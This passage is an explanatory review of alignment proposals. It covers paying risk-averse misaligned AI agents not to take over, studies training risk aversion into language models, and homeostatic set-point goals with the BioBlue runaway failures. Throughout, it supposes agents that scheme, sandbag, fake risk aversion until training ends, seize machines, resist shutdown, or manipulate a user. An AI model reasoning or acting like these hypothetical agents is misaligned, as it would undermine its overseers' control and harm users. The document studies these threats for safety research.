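e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

Forethought rounds this up to $394. For an agent that discounts future money by 10% a year, that is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day. More generally, if p is the agent's chance of payment when it cooperates and q its chance of a successful takeover, the payment must exceed

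x = (1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

The first and last rows of this table use the weak and strong agents' chances of getting away with a seizure in the laboratory:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance of payment | Payment needed (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | $25 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 89% | 90% | $450 |
| 95% | 90% | No amount is enough |

The size of the prize no longer affects the calculation. This fixes the problem with the laboratory's penalty of 0.1, which was too small to deter an agent that wanted as many simulations as possible. But the result now depends entirely on p being larger than q, and offering more money can't make up for a lack of trust.

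A much less risk-averse agent could still be affordable. If α is 0.000001, the agent is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral about everyday sums. Preventing the rebellion then takes a payment 10,000 times larger, about $3.93 million (Forethought rounds it to $3.94 million). That comes to roughly $1,000 a day, which may be cheap for the work of an agent that could take over the world.

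Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because the agent comes to prefer a small, likely gain from theft to a large, uncertain wage. Suppose it can either cooperate, with a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. When α is 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. When α is 0.1, $10 has more utility and stealing is worth 0.63, while cooperating can't be worth more than 0.51 whatever the wage. The agent switches to theft when α passes about 0.07. People could then get it to cooperate only by making payment more certain.

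### Buying honest work

Forethought argues that risk-averse agents could be as useful as risk-neutral ones. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take more risks with the fund's money. Developers could design an agent's pay to have the same effect.

Payment might persuade a misaligned agent to do work well that it would otherwise do badly on purpose. Suppose that solving a safety problem would cut the agent's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral agent would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while one with α = 0.01 would do it for about $2. Developers could also learn what the agent wants by giving it money to spend freely within safe limits. If it bought paperclips, for example, they could study it and take precautions.

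Alignment research is harder to buy because people often can't tell good work from bad. Forethought suggests audits, criticism from other AI systems, and delaying payment until people can judge the work. In the 51% example, a payment due in five years would have to be about $633. One reader of the proposal objected that a bribed agent does work only as good as people can measure, whereas an agent that cared about safety would try to do well even where nobody could check. Deferred payment reduces this problem, but only if the agent expects its employers to detect bad work eventually.

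### Teaching an agent to be cautious with money

Several of the suggested training methods are already in common use. Developers could include risk aversion in the written principles they train the model on, or train it on documents that describe AI systems as risk-averse. They could also reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions, or use steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs.

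Two further methods would use real resources. In Resource Lottery Training, the agent chooses between gambles, and training favours whichever option the target function ranks higher. The trainers then run the gamble and let the agent spend its winnings, subject to vetting. However, trainers can teach only a high α with small prizes. With α at 0.000001, an even chance of winning $100 or nothing is worth about an eighth of a cent less than $50, so a mildly risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral one would make almost the same choices in any lottery that trainers could cheaply run.

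Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning keeps the agent's ordinary training and adds a payment for each reward, sized so that every point of reward adds the same amount to the agent's utility. If a point adds 0.1 and α is 0.01, the agent is paid $10.54 for the first point, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth, because each extra dollar adds less utility. The policy with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected utility. This method doesn't train agents' attitudes to risk on pass-or-fail tasks, since every agent prefers the higher payment whatever its attitude to risk, so Forethought suggests letting agents bet on their own success.

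This method leaves the reward unchanged, so an agent that ignored its pay and sought only reward would score just as well. As with the coin in CoinRun, training can't distinguish the two goals. Forethought expects training to make agents care about resources anyway, because resources help with almost any task, and hopes that the payments would shape this drive.

Forethought's optimism about training such agents rests mostly on arguments rather than experiments. Trainers can calculate the right choice in a gamble, which they can't do for "follow instructions". The target is broad, since an agent may want paperclips or staples as long as it is risk-averse about getting them, and many values of α would work. The utility function is also simple, so agents might learn it before they can plan to deceive their trainers. As evidence for this last point, Forethought cites an experiment in which one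 pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. But a takeover would offer vastly more than any prize in training, and developers can't safely train agents on real opportunities to take over.

### From $100 to the universe

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests how far caution about small sums carries over to enormous ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical prizes far larger than the world economy. In these later gambles, one option stood for cooperation and another for rebellion.

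| Training | Chose to cooperate at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are tied | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering | 39% |

Training on prizes of $100 clearly affected choices about astronomical ones. But even the best models picked the rebellious option about a third of the time, and an agent with many chances to rebel needs to take only one. The prizes were also imaginary, so the experiment measures how a model answers quiz questions and only indirectly what an agent would do with a real opportunity.

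In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gave them to one copy of a model, the teacher. A second copy learned to imitate the teacher's responses without seeing the statements. The training used open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance and charity, and left out the menus of numerical gambles used in the test.

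The method worked unevenly on the four open models the researchers trained. On the standard test, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, training directly on gambles worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student also became too cautious and turned down every favourable bet in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

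All four models also came to favour smaller, earlier rewards, which could make deferred payment expensive. The $633 due in five years is based on a discount rate of 10% a year. At 50% a year, the payment would have to be about $3,000. The models' stated interest in power changed only modestly.

### How cautious current models are

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes that models already have in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They had models choose between a guaranteed amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the guaranteed amount at which each model stopped gambling. For GPT-4.1 this was about 7.6 tokens. For GPT-5.6 it was about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They think newer models are increasingly just calculating the gamble's average payoff and choosing whichever option is larger, which would also explain why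 rewording the question affects most of them so little.

Frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. In gambles that paid either half or one and a half times the average payout, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of that average for certainty when the average was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. An agent with α at 0.01 would also become more cautious, but by much more, giving up about 1% at $10 and 50% at $10 million. Even with α at 0.000001, an agent would give up 43% at $10 million. If answers about money are a guide, none of these models seems cautious enough for Forethought's deals.

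Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models in more realistic scenarios. In one, it chose a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. But its stated reasons were that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its mistakes. If those were its real reasons, the choice reflected support for human control, which is a different trait from risk aversion and arguably a better one. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' explanations may not reflect how they decide, and that choices between lotteries may not predict whether a model will break rules when it works as an agent.

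Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Risk aversion can therefore arise without anyone aiming for it, though the results for the newer models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests suggest that it can also fade as models get better at calculation.

### Agents that expect to win

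No wage will stop an agent that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Forethought accepts this, and proposes making deals with earlier agents, or with the same agent earlier in its training, while they still suspect that an apparent opportunity might be a test. Those agents could then help align the later ones. Risk aversion is then a way to gain time and labour, but the most powerful agents need some other safeguard.

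One reader thought people might be better off if early agents gambled on a takeover, because a failed attempt would expose the agent and provide striking evidence of the danger. Cautious agents might instead wait until they were stronger. Thornley replied that agents would try only if they had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that many failed attempts would look ambiguous or never become public. A paid agent could supply evidence more safely, since anyone with access could give it money, tell it to donate the money to a certain charity and see whether it obeyed.

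The reader agreed that risk-averse agents would probably be preferable, but still expected a failed takeover to convince far more people than a deal made in a laboratory. The reader also worried that caution might generalise too far and produce a scheming agent that never takes any risk, including the risk of accepting a deal. Neither training experiment tested this, because an agent can choose "cooperate" from a menu without confessing anything.

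Whether p exceeds q also depends on whether the agent believes people's promises. Developers control nearly everything an agent sees, and both developers and users are likely to make fake offers. The world may have changed radically by the time a deferred payment is due. Forethought recommends actually paying agents during training and use, keeping certain channels free of false offers, and setting up legal bodies such as trusts to make the payments. Small wages help because people can build a long record of paying them. But that record would cover ordinary work, and an agent could reasonably doubt that people would act the same way after it revealed that it had been working against them.

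### Bribes, threats and catastrophes

If developers can win an agent's cooperation with a small payment, a rival might too. Forethought replies that the agent will care more about which offer it trusts than about which is larger. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. This protects developers only while the agent trusts them more, since a rival with a better reputation would win even if it offered slightly less.

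Threats are more troubling, because a CARA function has an upper limit on utility but no lower limit. In one of Forethought's examples, an agent with an α of 0.01 per paperclip wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Someone could therefore extort this agent with a threat it hardly believed, so the developers' better reputation would be little help.

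Such an agent might also take over to prevent disasters. Forethought answers that the agent values softening a disaster almost as much as preventing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent. If the agent rebels, the chance falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the agent has a 51% chance of having $394 to soften the blow. That leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of a softened one, which is about a fiftieth as bad for the agent. Together, these are equivalent to a chance of just under 10% of the full catastrophe, so at this wage the agent barely prefers to cooperate.

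The answer is weaker for an agent that cares only about human welfare, because a risk attitude that makes a paperclip-loving agent safer could make this one more dangerous. If it were risk-averse about welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, just to avoid a tiny chance of a hellish future. Forethought says the agent might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare, and prefers agents that follow instructions within limits.

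### Copies and further training

A company may run a million copies of an agent at once. If each copy cares only about its own wealth, the company has to pay each one. At 10 cents a day per copy, this costs $100,000 a day, but with α at 0.000001 it would cost about $1 billion. Forethought suggests that the company defer part of the payment, or pay such an agent to reveal any misalignment before making so many copies.

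Sharing their winnings would not make copies with CARA act as if they were risk-neutral, provided their gambles were independent. The average of e^(−αw) over two independent gambles combined is the product of the separate averages, so an agent that would turn down each gamble would also turn down both together. An agent with α = 0.01 would choose $40 over a coin toss for $100, and would also choose $4,000 over a hundred such tosses, even though the tosses would bring in $5,000 on average and less than $4,000 only about 2% of the time. However, copies that plotted together might have a better chance of taking over than one acting alone, and would rebel if that raised q above p.

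An agent might decide that such choices are foolish and abandon its risk aversion. Forethought agrees that they look unwise but notes that CARA meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so nobody can drain the agent's money through a cycle of trades. This removes one reason for the agent to change its mind, but it could find another.

Later training may be the greater threat to an agent's risk aversion. Forethought acknowledges that rewards for capability could counteract what an agent learned from lotteries, which is partly why it wants to attach payments to all of the agent's reinforcement learning. An agent that already had large ambitions could also fake risk aversion until its training ended. Zhang and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues tested models soon after teaching them to be risk-averse. Finding out whether the trait lasts would require training those models further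 on long, profitable tasks that reward bold choices, then offering them the same gambles again.

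## An agent with needs that can be satisfied

A risk-averse agent still prefers more money to less, however little the extra is worth to it. But animals want many things only up to a point. A thirsty rat stops drinking when it has had enough, and drinking much more would harm it. Its body keeps water, salt, temperature and blood sugar within narrow ranges, a process physiologists call homeostasis. Some researchers think AI agents would be safer with goals of this kind, because an agent that has enough would seem to have no reason to take more.

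### Reward for getting closer

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn homeostasis into a reward function. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point h*, the level the body tries to hold. The animal's drive D measures how far it is from its set points:

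D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for eating, drinking or anything else is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the agent has one quantity to regulate, with a set point of 10, and let n be 4 and m be 2, so that the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Moving from 6 to 9 lowers the drive from 16 to 1, which gives a reward of 15. Moving another 3 units, to 12, raises the drive from 1 to 4, which gives a reward of −3.

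If n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the model predicts that a hungry animal finds a larger portion more rewarding. Starting from 6, one unit of food gives a reward of 7 and two units give 12. Food is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal, so three units give a reward of 33 to an animal that starts at 3. Rats do work harder for larger portions and when they have gone longer without food. The model also predicts that animals prefer a certain portion to a gamble with the same average size. Starting from 6, a certain two units give a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing gives 8 on average.

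When an agent has to regulate two quantities, a shortage of one can reduce the reward for restoring the other. The meal that takes an animal from 6 to 9 gives a reward of 15 if the animal isn't thirsty. If it is also 4 units short of water, the reward is √512 − √257, or about 6.6, and if it is 8 units short, only about 2. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus.

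Animals also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers presented a cue each day and then injected animals with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature became smaller. On the ninth day, the researchers presented the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the model, an animal learns to warm itself in response to the cue because this keeps it closer to its set point later.

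Digestion takes time, so the animal has to estimate what food or water will do for it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it does this from taste and smell. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. Yet when they got water by both routes, they stopped at the same total. On this account, the estimate produces the reward, while the absorbed water ends the thirst. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why the animal seeks out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

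Very tasty food can make an animal eat past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward. Suppose the set point is 10, T is 4 and the animal eats one unit at a time. The unit that takes it from 10 to 11 earns −1 + 4 = 3, and the next earns −3 + 4 = 1. The animal stops at 12 because another unit would earn −5 + 4 = −1. A small bonus for each unit, with no limit on the total, is therefore enough to make an agent overshoot a goal that can be satisfied.

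Most of these results were known before the model, and Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of the drive partly to fit them, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later extended the model to explain dopamine responses that vary with an animal's need for salt and with taste.

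### Leaving and coming back

If approaching a set point earns a reward, an agent might seem to have a reason to wander off and return again and again. It doesn't, because leaving costs at least as much as returning earns. Adding up the discounted rewards from a starting drive D₀ gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping the later drives low. This is a step-by-step version of Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem, that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same aim as long as the animal discounts the future.

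Without discounting, the equivalence fails. If one agent goes from 6 straight to 10 and stays there, and another drops to 2 before going to 10, both earn 16 when γ is 1, because only the first and last states count. When γ is 0.9, the first still earns 16, but the second earns −48 + 0.9 × 64 = 9.6. An undiscounted agent is like one that wants the humans to "ultimately wind up in control", in that neither agent's objective depends on what happens on the way.

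### Several limited goals instead of one unlimited one

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, wants AI agents to have several goals of this kind. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, which he wrote with Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, argues that set points lower the stakes of each goal and so reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. Overshooting a set point is bad for the goal itself, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule against excess. For things that people can use in unlimited amounts, such as money, he recommends diminishing returns instead, much as Forethought does.

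Suppose the laboratory's agent should finish 10 batches of simulations for each of two research groups, and its penalty is the sum of the two squared distances. Each group has 6 batches so far, so the penalty is 16 + 16 = 32. If the agent runs four more batches, it can divide them in different ways:

| Extra batches for group A | Extra batches for group B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
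| 8 | 0 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows show the effect of eight extra batches. Giving them all to group A leaves the penalty unchanged, because A ends up as far above its target as it was below. An agent that earned one point per batch would score the same in rows with equal totals. The penalty also grows faster the longer a need is neglected. If one quantity drifts away from its set point by one unit per step, the first step adds 1 to the penalty and the tenth adds 19.

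Learning such goals by trial and error might be fairly safe too. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that knew nothing began 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Each small step away was penalised, so the agent turned back long before reaching a dangerous state. But every action in that simulation moved the agent by a single unit, and an AI agent that can delete a database in one action may not get a small penalty first to warn it.

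### Language models that lost their balance

Pihlakas has built benchmarks to test whether agents can pursue goals like these. An earlier set placed agents in eight grid worlds where they could overconsume, neglect one goal for another or exhaust a shared resource. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) replaced the grids with purely numerical tasks. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each. At every step the model received the current quantities, separate rewards for each goal and the run's full history so far, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

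| Task | What the model chose | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Manage a resource that regrows | How much to harvest | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Hold one quantity near a target | How much to add | Both models largely succeeded |
| Hold two independent quantities near their targets | How much to add to each | Both pushed one quantity far above its target |
| Build up two totals with diminishing returns | How to divide up to 10 units | Both fed one total and neglected the other |

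On the first task, GPT-4o mini's errors were wasteful but harmless. In one run it harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in a repeating cycle while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20. Under the task's formula, it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock.

The third task went much worse. Random changes pushed each quantity up or down, and the model could add to a quantity but not remove anything, so when a quantity was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall. In one run GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it finished 227 above the target of 100. In another run the model added 15, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 by step 99. The quantity ended 10,978 above the target. At step 99 the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for having too much.

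Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake on the fourth task. After the first ten steps, it put all 10 units into the first total on every step, leaving the totals at 1,076 and 154. Its harvest rewards added up to about 254 points, while an even balance would have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance on the final step alone was 460. The models did better when told that they needed to balance the two totals, but some runs still failed in the same way.

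Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each model failed. They published selected logs and all the raw data, because averages would hide that failures start at different steps and affect different quantities. Some runs succeeded throughout. The logs show that these runaways happen but don't provide a failure rate to compare with other models. The two models tested are also small and by now old.

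The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent answers, fall back on maximising when unsure, or have learned to maximise from training that adds rewards together without diminishing returns. Copying seems the most likely explanation for a sequence that rises by five each time, since the model was losing heavily by any measure of reward. Pihlakas and colleagues also report that models usually don't recover once they go wrong, which would fit copying because each bad answer adds another example to copy. Hiding the earlier answers from the model would help test this explanation.

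BioBlue shows that describing a limited goal to a model doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. But nobody trained these models with a homeostatic reward, so the experiment doesn't test Pihlakas's main proposal. The experiment also included a consumption reward with no upper limit, like the bonus for tasty food, although that reward was far too small to justify the runaways.

### Certainty still has value

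Even an agent that pursues its set points perfectly may want more than it seems to need. For squared distance, the expected penalty has two parts:

E[(h − h*)²] = (average h − h*)² + variance of h

Once the agent's average result is on target, the first part is 0, but the agent can still reduce the second part by making the result more certain.

Suppose the manager wants 10 batches by Friday. If the agent uses its own machines, it will finish 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 because some batches crash. Its expected penalty is 4. If it seizes the other machines as spares, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.25. If the manager catches it and switches it off before any batch finishes, the penalty is 100. The agent therefore gains by seizing the machines if its chance q of getting away with it satisfies

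0.25q + 100(1 − q) < 4

This holds when q is above about 96%. The takeover threshold was 91% for the agent that only wanted its simulations finished by Friday, so the strong agent with a 95% chance would no longer take over, but a slightly stronger one still would.

But Pihlakas is right that the stakes are lower. Taking over the approval step can't bring the penalty below 0, so it can never gain this agent more than 4 points. An extra penalty of 5 for doing so would deter this agent however powerful it became, which isn't true of the agent that wanted as many simulations as possible. The advantage shrinks if the agent has to hold its set point indefinitely. With the same expected penalty of 4 every week and a weekly γ of 0.99, the total at stake is 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400.

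People are a major source of variance. The manager changes her mind, other groups submit urgent jobs, and anyone with access can switch machines off. An agent could make its results steadier by restricting what people can do. Adding more set points doesn't remove this incentive, because the agent still gains by making each one more certain to be met.

A tolerance range would help. If any number of batches from 6 to 14 carried no penalty, and the results followed a bell curve, the agent would miss the range only about 5% of the time and would gain little from further effort. Designers could also penalize effort, so that the agent stopped when extra certainty wasn't worth the work. But a capable agent could start a second program that pursues the same set point and has no penalty for effort. Designers might penalize the agent for any harm that program does to the agent's other goals, but this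 protects only what those goals cover.

### When the agent is running out

Pihlakas's argument works best for an agent whose needs are already met. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can behave very differently when it is short of something it needs to keep working. The agent in the paper has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and it has to stop for good when the budget reaches 0. It aims for the highest total reward, so it has no set point, but it does need to keep its budget above 0.

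In their example the budget is a user's patience. The user's reaction to an answer is worth +10 if she is satisfied, +1 if she is neutral, −20 if she is dissatisfied and −100 if she is very dissatisfied. The agent has 10 points of patience left and one answer to give. Since the conversation ends at 0, it can't lose more than 10:

| Answer | Possible reactions | Average for the user | Average for the agent |
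|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. Making the worst reaction count as −1,000 wouldn't change its choice, because the agent would still lose only 10. Designers would instead have to make the moderate answer more attractive by raising the reward for a neutral reaction above 9.

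If a long conversation lies ahead, the same agent with little patience left does the opposite and keeps asking for more detail, because it would lose all its future rewards if the user left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a low budget favours survival when it looks far ahead and acts recklessly when it is near the end. With a large enough budget, it picks the answer with the best average reward. Their model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities. Under those assumptions, a limited resource and a long future are enough to create an incentive to survive.

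Whether an agent with set points would resist shutdown depends on how its designers count the time afterwards. If rewards stop at shutdown, an agent already at its set points loses nothing by being shut down, because any change could only move it away from them. An agent far from its set points would want to stay on until it reached them. But if the utility function covers the laboratory itself, unfinished batches still count after shutdown, so even a satisfied agent has a reason to keep running.

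### Choosing set points for people

Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the quantities an agent keeps in balance could be measured in another body, such as a human's. A limit would then stop the agent from overfeeding a person because feeding her once earned a reward. A health assistant with a target of 10,000 steps a day would also have no reason to make its user walk 50,000. But a set point doesn't ensure that the measurement is accurate. The assistant could still strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, as Byrnes imagined, and stop the machine at exactly 10,000.

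Somebody also has to choose the set points. If the doctoral student's assistant has a set point of eight hours for her sleep and she sleeps for three, the penalty is 25, and the assistant has a reason to lock her account. If she can change the set point, the assistant can lower its penalty by persuading her that three hours is enough. If only the laboratory can change it, the assistant serves the laboratory's idea of her welfare.

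The choice of units matters as much as the target. Measuring sleep in minutes instead of hours multiplies its penalty by 3,600 because the distance is squared, so designers need weights to compare sleep with money, company or free time. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that conflicts arise within one person as well as between people. Squared distances favour whoever is worst off, since one person who is four units short adds 16 to the penalty, while four people who are each one unit short add 4 in total. But that comparison assumes a unit of shortage means the same for everyone.

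Many human interests have no obvious best amount. The set point for the manager's control over the machines could be "complete", but an agent might then resist when she wanted to hand some of that control to a colleague. Honesty and fairness are even harder to express as quantities to keep in balance. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution shaped both an animal's set points and how steeply its drive rises as it moves away from them. The designers of an AI agent would have to choose both, including for needs that people can't measure in their own bodies.

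## Measuring the reward function of the brain

The designers of an AI agent could try to find out which set points and weights brains already use, instead of choosing them themselves. Most people come to care about others, so designers who knew the brain's reward function could start from one that often works. Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone both recommend this approach and rely on the same picture of how the brain is organised.

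### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) claims that this system starts out like a neural network with random weights. It has inborn learning rules and large-scale wiring, but until it has learned something, its signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It controls reflexes and supplies the rewards that the learning system learns from. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the steering system to the part of a chess program that checks for checkmate and gives the reward.

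The steering system can't contain an inborn circuit for everything that matters to a modern person. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would almost certainly feel shame, yet the genome can't specify which of his neurons will come to represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering system, such as fleeing or laughing. Babies laugh when someone tickles them, which Byrnes explains as an inborn reaction to mild danger in a safe setting. A predictor that learns what usually precedes laughter can later respond to a joke, and the steering system then reacts to the predictor without having any concept of a joke.

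### The evidence and the doubts

Part of the evidence is that the genome can hardly list every neuron's connections. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and the genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is under a sixth of a bit per cell. Byrnes thinks these cells' connections are random on a small scale. If so, other neurons must learn to use the mixed signals. Comparable cells in genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections. He also argues that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, so what each area does must depend mostly on what it learns. But he says his confidence comes mainly from how many facts about the brain and behaviour he has explained this way, which is hard for others to check.

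Several teams have recently sorted the neurons of the whole mouse brain into types by the genes they use, and found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, rather than in the cortex and cerebellum, which have the most neurons. Chen and Macosko argue that evolution enlarged the learning system by copying a few kinds of cell many times, whereas new reflexes and drives needed new kinds of cell. Researchers can also make rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells. People have felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

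The stimulation results are better evidence about rewards than the maps, because many types of cell need not mean many types of reward. Chen and Macosko illustrate the steering system's complexity with swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles and has little to do with reward. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two systems and for help with the writing, so the paper isn't independent support for his theory.

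Many scientists reject the claim that the cortex starts out useless. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker think it has inborn modules for particular tasks. Others say evolution "pretrained" it, so that it begins with some useful abilities. Studies of newborns might settle the question, but they are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Slightly older babies have had time to learn, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds. And if a newborn has a useful ability, it may come from the brainstem rather than the cortex.

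### The neglected question

Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what determines the reward. To study how rats learn, a researcher needs only something they like and something they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks, and doesn't need to know why a rat's brain treats cheese as good.

Marblestone sees the same gap in AI, arguing that researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored few training signals, while evolution seems to have given brains a great many specialised ones. Byrnes thinks the neglected question of what brains reward is also safer to study than how they learn, because the answer could help developers influence what AI agents want. Knowing how brains learn would help developers build more powerful agents whatever those agents wanted,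 so he would like everyone to stop working out the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress.

A full description of the reward function would be complicated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) points out that the brain has many separate rewards, that most are homeostatic, and that they saturate to different degrees. Food, unlike water, never quite stops being rewarding, perhaps because the body can store fat. The rewards also change over a lifetime. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won.

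### Ways to measure it

Mineault, Marblestone and 13 colleagues review several ways to find out what the brain is trained to do. Some are meant to identify its reward function and others its loss functions. A loss function is a measure of error that training reduces, such as how badly a network predicts the next word.

| Method | What researchers measure | What they infer | Mineault and colleagues' view |
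|---|---|---|---|
| Compare brains with artificial networks | Neural activity during a task | The loss function whose network best matches the activity | Current comparisons can't single one out |
| Map cells and connections | Wiring, cell types and genes | Which signals feed into reward | Valuable in flies, but tools for mammals are limited |
| Record dopamine neurons | Prediction errors | The rewards behind the errors | Possibly feasible, but the signals are mixed and change over time |
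| Inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour | A reward that would explain it | Promising, but limited to small problems and doubtful assumptions |
| Compare species | Drives that many animals share | The oldest parts of the reward function | Worth pursuing |

Researchers compare brains with artificial networks by training networks with different loss functions, showing them the same images or sounds as an animal or person, and checking which network's internal activity best predicts the brain's. This has taught neuroscientists a lot about perception, but Mineault and colleagues found that scores for vision had barely risen in six years on any of nine datasets. The scores are noisy, and the networks may be too alike. In one language study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of people listening to English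 podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains had not learned to translate German. Mineault and colleagues suggest choosing images and sounds on which rival networks disagree. Even so, the method seems better suited to finding out how the brain recognises a friend's face than why seeing one is rewarding.

Wiring diagrams, or connectomes, have been most informative in fruit flies, whose whole brain researchers have mapped. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This suggests that the fly learns from many separate signals instead of a single reward. Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, but that region is part of the learning system rather than the circuits that compute reward.

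So far, work on the mouse hypothalamus has traced individual circuits. Marblestone cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which found neurons involved in making isolation unpleasant and in increasing social contact when mice are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit that combines an animal's drive with social contact to control mating. Findings like these link a reward to a cause. A wiring diagram alone can't do this, because it shows which cells could affect the reward but not how much they do.

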